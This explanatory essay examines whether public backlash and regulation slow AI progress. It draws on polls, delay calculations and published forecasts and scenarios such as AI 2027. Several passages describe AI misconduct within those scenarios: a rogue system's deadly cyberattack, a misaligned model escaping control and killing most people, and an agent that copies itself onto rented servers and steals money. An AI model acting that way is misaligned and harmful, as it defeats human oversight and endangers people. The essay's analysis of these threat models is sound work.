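# Public backlash, regulation and the pace of AI progress in scenarios

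## What counts as a backlash, and what it could slow

A backlash against a technology is organised or widespread public opposition to it, expressed in polls, protests, votes, boycotts and lawsuits. Nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops have both faced backlashes, as has artificial intelligence in 2026. AI forecasters disagree about the effect of such opposition. Some expect anger over accidents, lost jobs or rising electricity bills to lead to rules that slow AI down, while others expect AI systems to keep improving at the same speed even as the anger grows.

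Much of this disagreement takes place in AI scenarios, which are written accounts of how AI might develop over some years, often with dates attached. A scenario writer has to decide what sets the capability pace, meaning how fast the best AI systems improve on some stated measure. The simplest choice is to fix the pace at the start by extending a past trend. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, does this for effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The report multiplies three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is 11.25, which it rounds down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. The report stresses that the trend may not hold, but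 the calculation does not account for events such as accidents or elections.

In other scenarios, events change the pace of AI progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a short story like this, which it presents as plausible but not as a main prediction. In the late 2020s, AI systems can replace people in much of AI research, and the United States and China each merge their AI companies into a national project. A rogue system then carries out a cyberattack that takes down critical infrastructure and kills hundreds of people. The international community sees the attack as a warning shot, and states agree to limit the size of new training runs. The limits might be mild or might stop new runs entirely. A backlash scenario follows the same sequence, except that the event angers the public and that anger leads to regulation.

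### From harm to rule

In the full loop, a harm draws public notice, notice leads to political demand, demand produces a rule, and the rule affects the pace of AI progress, which then alters which harms come next. *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, calls this a "common reform cycle" and cites cars, television and the internet. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Dickinson sees much the same sequence of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press to ChatGPT, and deplores it. The two writers' agreement is some evidence for the pattern, because their politics on regulation are opposite. But both argue from examples, and a list of technologies that ended up with rules doesn't show how often fear led to no legislation.

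Every link in the chain can fail, starting with the trigger. A backlash needs a visible harm, job loss or event that sets it off or lets a pending rule pass, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did. Some dangers may be too hard to see to have that effect. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that the danger of AI systems that can automate AI research may be less apparent than that of systems able to do harm directly. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI.

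People may also notice AI and get angry without objecting to any one thing. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Wording probably explains part of the spread. Quinnipiac University got its 77% by asking whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News and YouGov, who got 55%, attached no such condition and asked about the speed of research and development. Fox News, which got 59% in January, asked about the *use* of AI. Only Quinnipiac's wording comes close to a policy that a legislator could draft into a bill.

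A government may refuse even a focused demand. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems and some industry leaders had called for a slower pace, the Trump administration rejected a slowdown. Donald Trump cited competition with China, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Barnett lists other political obstacles, including the influence of AI companies, which he rates as reversible, and society's growing dependence on AI, which he rates as difficult to reverse.

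Finally, a rule can pass but address something other than the pace of AI progress. A law that requires labels on AI-generated video might satisfy the people who asked for it without affecting any training runs. Dickinson adds that established firms tend to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and that such rules entrench those firms. In AI, several established firms run frontier laboratories, so a burdensome rule could reduce the number of competitors without slowing the leaders much.

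Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, restates a dilemma about timing that David Collingridge set out in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, control would be easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify slowing it. Once the harms are apparent, control has become expensive and difficult. Backlash mostly comes at the late stage, because people get angry about harms they can see. Dickinson and Barnett draw opposite lessons from this kind of problem. Dickinson argues that early rules codify guesses and can lock in early designs, so legislators should mostly hold back and rely on general law. Barnett argues that nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return has passed, so governments should build the means of control now, while that is still easy. They disagree about whether a bad early rule or a missing one is easier to correct.

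### Research, deployment and five channels

Frontier research is work that extends what a technology can do, such as training a more capable AI model or running a new kind of experiment. Deployment is building, selling or using what research has already made possible. A policy can stop one without restricting the other. Under the regime Barnett describes, states would prohibit training above a set amount of computing power while existing systems kept running. A ban on AI in hiring would restrict deployment but not research. Training is also much easier to police, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, by Barnett's figures, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. The boundary would blur if models came to do AI research themselves, because using a model would then advance the frontier.

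A rule can affect frontier research through five channels. The most direct is a ban on the work or a permission gate, which requires an authority's approval before work can begin or continue. A temporary halt is called a moratorium, and researchers can adopt one voluntarily or because the law requires it.

Governments can also withdraw public money, which can slow research where the state funds it, but the state funds rather little frontier AI work. Chesterman reports that by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. In 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

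Rules that never mention research could also slow AI progress by restricting what training needs, such as chips, electricity and buildings. A handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, so Barnett considers new production fairly easy to track, and far easier than chips already sold. The 2026 votes against data centres could also limit inputs by making land and power harder to get.

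A backlash could also slow AI progress by reducing expected sales. Companies pay for research partly in the hope of selling the results, so a rule on deployment that shrinks the market can also shrink the research budget, though with a lag and only if investors expect the rule to last. Distrust may have some of this effect even without a rule, since people adopt technologies more slowly when they do not trust them, as Brookings notes. In the calculation by Genewein and colleagues, the term that lower expected sales could reduce is the 2.5-fold yearly growth in hardware spending.

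Finally, legal risk, public hostility or a cancelled grant can push researchers out of a field or a country. Barnett judges that relatively few people can meaningfully advance the AI frontier, which suggests that losing a modest number of them could slow progress. Departures would matter less if AI systems took over the research.

### Where the work goes

When a rule blocks work in one setting, the work may resume in another place, with another funder or by another method. Chesterman observes that most states outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws, partly for fear of driving innovation elsewhere. Barnett worries that researchers would move to countries that refuse to cooperate with monitoring. Moves between methods get less attention and may be harder to stop. If a law caps the computing power in any one cluster, developers can try to spread a training run over many small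 clusters. If it caps training, they can run finished models for longer on each problem, which also improves what the models can do. Because work can relocate, progress usually slows more inside a regulated country than it does worldwide.

Catch-up is faster progress after a restriction ends, which recovers part of the lost time. It happens because a ban on one activity rarely stops related work, such as theoretical research and improvements to chips. Barnett notes that states expecting a prohibition might also stockpile computing power. A one-year moratorium can therefore delay progress by much less than a year.

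A backlash might even speed up AI development. As Barnett says, a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. Those rivals may see the slowdown as a chance to get ahead. A government may also respond to calls for restraint by promising to race harder. Trump's remarks fit that description, though they are evidence about motive and only weak evidence about the pace of development.

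### Measuring pace and delay

Showing that a rule slowed AI requires a measure of how fast AI was progressing. The best known comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of largely software tasks and then tested AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In METR's original data, the time horizon of the most capable models doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, according to a January update (METR, 2026). By November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The horizon grows a little over threefold a year at the older rate and about tenfold at the newer one.

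The time horizon measure has known weaknesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A constant error in the horizons would not distort an estimate of delay, because delay depends on the ratios between horizons, where the error cancels out. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a problem that does not cancel out. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The problem is mostly between 2 and 30 minutes, and the leading models are already past that range.

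The more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with figures on actual work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October. If Naam is right, the time horizon can still show a slowdown, but a one-month delay on the benchmark may not mean a one-month delay in useful work.

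Given some measure, the delay equals the progress lost, in logarithms, divided by the normal rate of progress:

delay = ln(expected level ÷ actual level) ÷ ln(normal growth factor per year)

The delay is expressed as a length of time. Calculating it requires logarithms because growth is exponential, so equal ratios take equal times. Suppose that a year after a rule took effect, the best model had a horizon of 25 hours when the trend pointed to 100. The shortfall would be a factor of four, or two doublings. That is a delay of 7.2 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or 14 months with the older doubling time of 7 months. If progress then sped up from a doubling every 3.6 months to one every 3 months, it would return to the trend in three years.

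The formula also gives a rough idea of what a partial restriction could do. Imagine a law that froze the computing power used in training for one year and left algorithms alone. On the growth factors from Genewein and colleagues, the field would lose 1.5 × 2.5, or 3.75, out of a normal 11.25, a delay of about six and a half months. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary enormously, however, and Barnett cites a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the top of that range the same freeze would cost less than three months. This is why Barnett thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research as well as on computing power. (The example assumes that algorithms improve just as fast when researchers have less computing power to experiment with, which is doubtful.)

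The normal rate of progress is hard to establish because nobody can observe it once a rule is in force, and in AI the rate itself is changing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. An analyst who extended the older trend could miss a real delay entirely, because the slowed pace might still look normal.

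Comparison with a country or field that had no such rule helps show how much the rule slowed progress, and it is the only practical method for older technologies, which have no equivalent of the time horizon. Four questions make very different cases comparable: how large the backlash was, what rule followed, if any, what happened to deployment, and what happened to frontier research relative to the comparison country or field. If researchers moved from the regulated country to the comparison country, research fell in one and rose in the other, so the gap between them overstates how much the rule slowed research worldwide.

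## Public anger in the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario in which AI overtakes human ability by the end of 2027. The public grows angrier as the story goes on, but AI research hardly slows. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks, according to *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a reply to critics by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario.

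AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its own AI systems to speed up AI research, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the "race" ending, AI systems escape human control and eventually kill almost everyone, while in the "slowdown" ending people keep control. The authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, so it better reflects what they expected public anger to achieve.

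### From a street protest to an oversight committee

AI 2027 first mentions the public in its section on late 2026. Junior software engineers are struggling because AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, and many other people fear they will lose their jobs next. In Washington, 10,000 people protest against AI. No policy follows, and the stock market ends the year up 30%.

For the first half of 2027 the public has little new to react to, because OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself. In July its American competitors, now about six months behind, push for immediate regulation to slow it down, but they fail because OpenBrain already has the President's support. OpenBrain then releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of its in-house model, which is a commercial success. The company's net approval that month is -35%, with 25% of Americans approving, 60% disapproving and 15%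 unsure. The competitors act out of commercial interest, and nothing in the story connects their campaign to the voters who might have supported it.

By August the White House understands that AI is deeply unpopular. It offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market, and then concentrates on beating China. The new restrictions it does impose that month, including wiretaps on OpenBrain's staff and tighter limits on chip exports, are meant to help America win the race.

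In October, a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo with evidence that Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest system, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The newspaper also reports that the system could help make biological weapons and automate most white-collar jobs. The "massive backlash" that follows is much larger than before, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots help it along. Congress issues subpoenas, and many legislators call stopping AI their top priority. One American in five names AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

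Even so, Congress passes no law to limit AI research. The White House instead expands an existing defence contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee that includes both government officials and company leaders. It acts because officials worry about job losses, misalignment and one private company becoming too powerful.

The backlash changes who makes the decision. In September, OpenBrain's safety team had already asked the company's leaders to stop using Agent-4, but the leaders hesitated because DeepCent was only two months behind. After the leak, the worried researchers make much the same case to the committee and get much the same reply. The committee can stop internal use of the model, so it could act as a permission gate, but in the race ending it votes 6–4 to carry on. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so the outcome of a nationwide backlash depends on a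 very small group.

Public opinion has almost no influence after that vote. In November, China offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans favour negotiating, but the President continues the race. By the end of the year the economy is booming and the public has turned optimistic. When job losses accelerate in 2028, AI systems inside the government handle the transition so well that people are happy to be replaced.

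In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, and AI 2027 gives "immense public pressure" as one reason, alongside the members' own fears. This is the only point in either ending where public anger clearly helps to slow frontier research. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, which made AI research 70 times faster, and builds a more transparent model that makes it only 20 times faster. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every mental task, arrives in April 2028 instead of December 2027. Public pressure accounts for only part of this delay of about four months.

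Public pressure continues but has little further effect. In February 2028 the President chooses to race again. By the March primaries most voters want AI to stop, but every candidate promises some mix of winning the race and staying safe.

### Why the anger has so little effect

Secrecy matters most because the public learns about Agent-4 only when it is already producing a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that speed, a two-month congressional inquiry would span more than eight years of progress at the ordinary human rate. AI 2027 explains in a footnote that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to stop the company.

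Some critics doubted that a company could keep its best systems hidden. Max Harms expected AI companies to release models as strong as Agent-3. Anton Leicht argued that companies would have to deploy their models widely and successfully to keep attracting investment, and that this would expose them to a backlash. The AI Futures Project replied that the period of very fast progress would last only about a year, and that private demonstrations would keep investors funding the companies during that time. It pointed to Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $30 billion before it had made any product.

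That example is weaker than it looks because OpenBrain, unlike a small company without a product, depends on customers. In 2026 it has annual computing costs of $40 billion and revenue of $35 billion. It could sell older models while hiding the newest, roughly as it does in the story, but this depends on the period of rapid progress being short. If that period lasted three years, the company would probably have to show investors and customers much more, and the public would have longer to respond.

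Fear of China is another major reason the United States keeps racing. The White House believes that it must keep developing AI or lose catastrophically, and the theft of an earlier OpenBrain model in February has made that fear more credible. China approaches American diplomats about a deal in August and makes a better offer in November, but both attempts fail. American leaders never find out whether a treaty would have held, so their decision to keep racing reflects a preference for staying ahead. This is one of the scenario's more realistic assumptions, since Donald Trump also cited competition with China when he rejected a slowdown in September 2026.

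The assumption that voters are easy to placate seems less secure. Placating them is easier because the economic damage is still modest when the leak comes. AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only about one point in a year and remains within its historical range. Job training might look inadequate if unemployment had risen by five points, or if share prices had fallen. The timing also helps the White House, because no national election takes place between the company's -35% rating in July 2027 and the decisive months at the end of the year.

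The method behind AI 2027 also tends to leave out successful backlashes. The scenario follows the single course of events its authors thought most likely, step by step, so it omits a disruption with a 30% chance of happening. The AI Futures Project made this point in response to Yitzi's rival scenario, in which a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The group used 30% as an illustrative figure for each of these three shocks. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. So the small role of public anger in AI 2027 does not mean that its authors thought a disruptive backlash very unlikely.

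### The 4% forecast

The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, who goes by Philip, thought the scenario underestimated how unhappy people would be about AI systems that can hack on their own. The AI Futures Project stood by its forecast that only 4% of people would name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in 2027. The poll asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country in their own words. An issue can worry many people and still score low, because they have to think of it before inflation, immigration and other problems.

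The group expected such a low figure because AI's most frightening capabilities would remain secret and because the poll's results are hard to shift even on issues many people worry about. Climate change had scored 1% the month before, and the group doubted that an autonomous hacking AI would cause more than four times as much concern.

The 4% figure seems to contradict the 20% who name AI after the leak. Most likely, the 4% describes the months before October 2027, while the secret is still kept. It cannot be an average for the whole year if the later figure lasts until December, since three months at 20% would produce an annual average of 5% even if nobody mentioned AI in the other nine. If so, a single leak multiplies the share naming AI by five within weeks. That is a much bolder forecast than the 4%, particularly because AI 2027 had just argued that the poll barely moves.

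### The polls and protests of 2026

So far, Gallup's figures fit the cautious half of the forecast better. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table has no separate category for AI. The nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", was at 1% in August and September 2026, after rounding to zero in May and June. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 adults, so 1% is around ten people and the rise could easily be chance.

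Secrecy cannot fully explain these low figures. By September 2026 the public knew that AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, which is close to the event Philip expected to cause an outcry. The other explanation, that the poll's results are hard to change, has fit the evidence better.

AI barely registers in Gallup's poll, but surveys that mention AI to respondents find much more concern about it. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, as Bull (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Chapman University found that Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that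 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

The scenario's approval rating of -35% for OpenBrain also looks plausible. Harms had expected AI companies to be more popular, but the AI Futures Project pointed out that OpenAI's net approval was already -24% in spring 2025. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by October 2026 most American voters did not trust the leaders of AI companies to act in society's interest. This is only rough support for the scenario's figure, because it measures trust rather than approval.

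AI's priority as a political issue lies somewhere between general dislike of AI and Gallup's strict test. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, surveyed 8,559 people in January and found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. A commentary on that survey in Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026) argued that negative feeling is a long way from political action, noting that Americans have disliked social media for ten years with little result.

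Others expect the gap to close. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, predicted that AI policy would be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, while acknowledging that AI did not appear on Gallup's list. In Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025), the community estimate for Gallup's January 2028 poll was 19.3%, with 136 forecasters. Another snapshot, probably earlier because it had only 96 forecasters, showed 11.7%. Reaching 19.3%, which nearly matches the scenario's figure after the leak, would take a roughly twentyfold increase on the September 2026 figure in 16 months.

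The protests of 2026 are harder to compare with the scenario's protest of 10,000 people in Washington. Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) covered a September rally by activists outside a technology conference. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) described an October protest outside OpenAI's headquarters that was part of a nationwide action. Neither event shows whether 10,000 people have gathered in one place, and a nationwide protest spreads its supporters over many cities. The demands also differ from those in the scenario, where people protest because they fear for their jobs. The October protesters focused on frontier research itself, calling for a freeze on rapid AI development and new rules from Congress.

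The scenario's accuracy is due to be formally judged in April 2028, under a bet between its authors and the researcher Jan Kulveit. In July 2025 the authors added a note to *AI 2027* that moved their median forecast for a superhuman coder a year and a half later, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply. In November 2025 they stressed that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level general AI, and that their medians had always been somewhat later. A December note gave 2030 as Lifland's median for the superhuman coder when the scenario was published, and corrected an error in a graph of the expected trend.

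Later dates would give public anger more time to affect events. If everything in the scenario happened 18 months later, the superhuman coder would arrive in September 2028, during a presidential campaign, and the leak would follow in April 2029. Voters could then choose a president before the fastest research began. In the original scenario, the first presidential election is in November 2028, at least seven months after superintelligence arrives.

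## Forecasts that disagree about whether backlash will delay advanced AI

*AI 2027* gives public anger a small role, but some forecasters expect it to delay advanced AI for decades. Others think regulation is unlikely to prevent AI's largest effects. They disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. A five-year delay could determine whether a particular kind of AI exists by 2043 but would hardly change a forecast of economic growth over the century.

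### A Three Mile Island for AI

Trevor Klee made one of the boldest forecasts of a long delay in an essay for a contest held by the philanthropic FTX Future Fund. He argued for a 2% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost all the work people do, would arrive by January 2043. The fund had put the chance at 20%.

In Klee's account, AI systems well short of AGI spread through the economy until one of them causes a heavily publicised mishap. The outcry leads to regulation that delays AGI by "a few decades at least". Klee models this on the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island. The accident killed nobody, but the United States authorised no new reactors until 2012.

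Klee imagines several such mishaps. In one, a school's automated security system keeps the doors locked during a shooting, and parents win a rule that people must be able to override any AI. In another, a drug cartel uses AI to invent new forms of methamphetamine. The Drug Enforcement Administration then takes charge of AI models, and even routine training requires months of paperwork. The override rule mainly restricts deployment, while the paperwork makes research wait for permission. Klee concedes that none of these rules would end AI development. To cause a delay of decades, they would have to accumulate until a new model was as hard to build as a nuclear plant, and Klee gives little reason to expect that beyond the nuclear analogy.

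The 2% figure is hard to defend. If backlash is the only reason to change the fund's estimate, going from 20% to 2% requires a 90% chance that backlash delays AGI past 2043. Klee admits to not understanding what information could move anyone from 20% to 2%, and adopts the lower number "for the sake of this contest", in which the fund offered $1.5 million for an argument that brought its estimate below 3%.

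So far, events have not followed Klee's sequence. AI agents had broken into outside computer systems by September 2026, but the Trump administration still rejected a slowdown. One possible reason is that when the nuclear industry had its accident, it already had a regulator that could refuse permission, while frontier AI training in the United States had no equivalent.

A backlash might also slow research without new laws, by making the work shameful. Mass layoffs, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence could lead people to see the whole field as evil. Researchers would then leave for other well-paid computing jobs, investors would sell their shares, and suppliers from cloud providers to law firms would drop AI companies to protect their reputations. Governments would also find it easier to agree on a ban, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War. AI researchers may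 be especially vulnerable because they are used to prestige and have little experience of being disliked.

Moral condemnation often fails to stop a technology. Video games and the internet kept growing despite plenty of it, and Americans' long dislike of social media has had little effect. Stigma probably works best against things few people use, and someone who relies on a chatbot at work has a reason not to treat its makers as criminals.

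### One factor among ten

A much lower estimate of the risk from regulation comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They asked whether AI would be doing nearly all valuable work by 2043 at a cost below $25 an hour. They listed ten things that must all go right, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied:

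0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × **0.70** × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%

The first five numbers cover algorithms, fast learning, running costs, robots, and the supply of chips and power. The 0.70 in bold is the chance that human regulation does not derail progress. The remaining four are the chances of avoiding delays from AI systems (which might advise people to slow down), wars, pandemics and economic depressions.

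Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call the 70% a guess. They expect pressure for regulation to rise enormously once computers can think and talk and people fear for their jobs, but they think the economic benefits will usually outweigh it. As examples of restraint, they cite nuclear power, human cloning, editing inheritable human genes, and consumer genetic tests in the United States between 2013 and 2017. Several of these are restraints on deployment, so they are weaker evidence that research can be restrained.

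Removing regulation from the calculation raises the paper's final estimate only from 0.4% to about 0.6%, because the five technical steps already make success so improbable. If those steps are treated as certain, the other five factors multiply to 38%, and removing regulation raises that by 16 percentage points, to 54%. The speed of AI progress since 2023 makes this second calculation more relevant than it was when the paper came out, although cheap robots and vast new supplies of chips are still far from certain.

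Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 30% risk of derailment is much smaller than the 90% that Klee needs. It would lower the Future Fund's 20% to 14%. The 30% also covers delays much shorter than decades. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected transformative AGI to arrive close to 2043 if it arrived by then at all, so a short delay could be enough to miss that date. They advise readers who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years to use a substantially lower estimate of the risk.

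### Gains, rivals and falling costs

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), who both worked at the research group Epoch AI, argue against a lasting delay in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They judge it "unlikely" that regulation of AI training and deployment will block explosive growth, which they define as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak in a single year. They accept that regulation may delay AI's economic effects, but they doubt that restrictions could hold for several decades, across most of the world, against strong incentives to break them.

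They doubt there will be a long delay because the gains from AI are so large, states are competing, and costs are falling. But they acknowledge that training depends on huge computing facilities that governments can find, which makes AI easier to regulate than it seemed a decade earlier, and that "large and visible alignment failures" might scare people into action.

AI that could replace most human labour might raise output by several orders of magnitude, which would give governments a strong reason to permit it and companies a strong reason to evade a ban. But politicians will be swayed by those gains only if they believe in them, as Jeffrey Heninger points out in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay on technologies that regulation has stopped. Policymakers have only a promise of enormous growth, which sounds much like the hype around other technologies. Voters who would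 lose their jobs may also doubt that the gains will reach them. The economic argument for permitting AI is therefore weakest before AI has transformed the economy, and it grows stronger as people come to depend on AI.

On competition, Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, where states cooperate but some still acquire the weapons. American policy in 2026 fits that expectation. Klee disagrees, because the Chinese government has often sacrificed growth to protect its control and might suppress AI if officials came to see it as a rival source of power. Daniel Kokotajlo gives another reason for doubt in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. If he is right, a country that regulates alone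 gives up less of its lead than its leaders fear.

Falling costs are the hardest of the three to answer, because they would undermine a rule even if every government supported it. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates of how long algorithmic efficiency took to double in computer vision, 16 months and 9 months. At those rates, the computing power needed for a given capability falls tenfold in two and a half to four and a half years. A government that limited large training runs would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting smaller and smaller computers. Heninger replies that algorithmic progress would slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talent moved to other industries. Much of the disagreement depends on this claim, which nobody has tested.

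Erdil and Besiroglu also cite England's attempt, from the 1780s to the 1840s, to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and England eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that a valuable technology is hard to contain once it exists. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a backlash against frontier research, since England never tried to stop its own inventors.

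### Technologies that stayed restrained

Heninger makes the same distinction in general terms, arguing that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. He was responding to people who thought a long halt to AI would require a global police state. For evidence, he draws on the research group AI Impacts' Resisted Technological Temptations project, which studied technologies that people had reasons to pursue but held back from.

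One of Heninger's cases is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. He says that no law explicitly bans it, but that opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research. Human challenge trials, which infect volunteers to test vaccines, are also very rare because of regulators. Most of his historical evidence is for global pauses of about 50 years, achieved through ordinary institutions.

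Heninger argues that the work did not move elsewhere because innovation is concentrated in a few cities and countries, in clusters that take a long time to build. When regulation destroys one cluster, another rarely replaces it. Russia and China approved Covid-19 vaccines before Western countries did, but Heninger reports that those vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West.

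The cases do not show how often a backlash succeeds. Heninger acknowledges that most technologies never face a ban, and his list also includes episodes without public fear, such as the Ming dynasty's decision to stop its treasure fleets and the break-up of the American telephone monopoly that funded Bell Labs. Some restraint was also incomplete, as when the Soviet Union signed treaties against biological weapons but kept developing them. He accepts that AI may be harder to restrain because researchers can work remotely and copy finished systems as software. But AI depends on a supply chain in which only a few companies can do the most advanced work.

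Molten salt reactors provide some evidence on whether restrained technologies later catch up. Heninger notes that an experimental one in China produces 2 megawatts of heat, and that its design follows an American reactor that produced 7 megawatts in the late 1960s. Work on these reactors seems to have resumed roughly where it stopped, with no sign yet of rapid catch-up.

AI could recover faster because chips would probably keep improving and accumulating during a pause. Kokotajlo warns that if an agreement to slow AI broke down, developers might have ten or even a hundred times more computing power than when the agreement began. Genewein and colleagues' hardware growth factors imply that computing power would grow tenfold in about 21 months and a hundredfold in three and a half years, provided investors kept spending at the same rate during the pause. A pause that limited research but let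 data centres multiply could therefore lose much of its effect soon after it ended.

### Who gets restrained in the scenarios

Scenario writers have to choose a particular rule, and that choice often affects the pace of AI more than the size of the outcry does. *The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each. The think tank chose them partly to provoke thought, so they are not a set of predictions.

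In the "Decentralised mayhem" ending, an American company publishes a capable model that anyone can download and modify. In December 2027, researchers remove its safeguards. Hackers use the altered model to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments, and protests break out in major capitals. By mid-2028, the United States, the European Union and China have banned the open publication of models trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

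People are furious with the whole industry, but the ban applies only to publication. Companies can still train a model of any size if they keep it private, and the largest models in this story had already used more than ten times the limit by mid-2026. Soon after the ban, the closed companies release stronger models and sell protection to small businesses that need it, so the backlash ends up giving the leading developers more customers.

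In the "Diplomacy" scenario, an AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers in late 2027 and collects about $140,000 through scams and theft. The American president responds by asking companies to pause deployments, but work on new capabilities resumes after an emergency summit. In 2029 a leading AI company asks the United States and China to ban models above a certain level of capability, including those used only inside companies. Neither country's leader will risk falling behind, so they restrict public releases and let internal development continue. In one ending, the limit on releases hampers safety research, because institutes outside the United States can no longer study the most advanced models.

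In "Silicon blackmail", people protest because automation has damaged their communities, but no new limit on AI follows. The story's earlier restriction on open models came after deepfake scandals and lobbying by AI company executives. In all three of these Centre for Future Generations stories, large public reactions restrict access to AI much more than they slow frontier research.

### A ten-year delay by agreement

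The longest delay is in *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In its main story, Plan A, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen described the aim as spreading development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

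Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The authors estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of those existing chips. Nearly all the chips go into data centres that both sides can inspect. The governments then set a limit on AI capabilities and raise it together, before pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Frontier research therefore needs government permission, a requirement that leaders in the Centre for Future Generations' scenario refuse to impose in 2029.

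Public opinion supplies only some of the political will. In 2028 both presidential candidates keep facing questions about AI and "try out increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail". Alexander says the government is persuaded by a series of "Mythos moments", a reference to Anthropic's Mythos model, which convince officials that events are slipping out of control. A wise president then offers China a deal. China accepts because it shares some of the same fears and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie.

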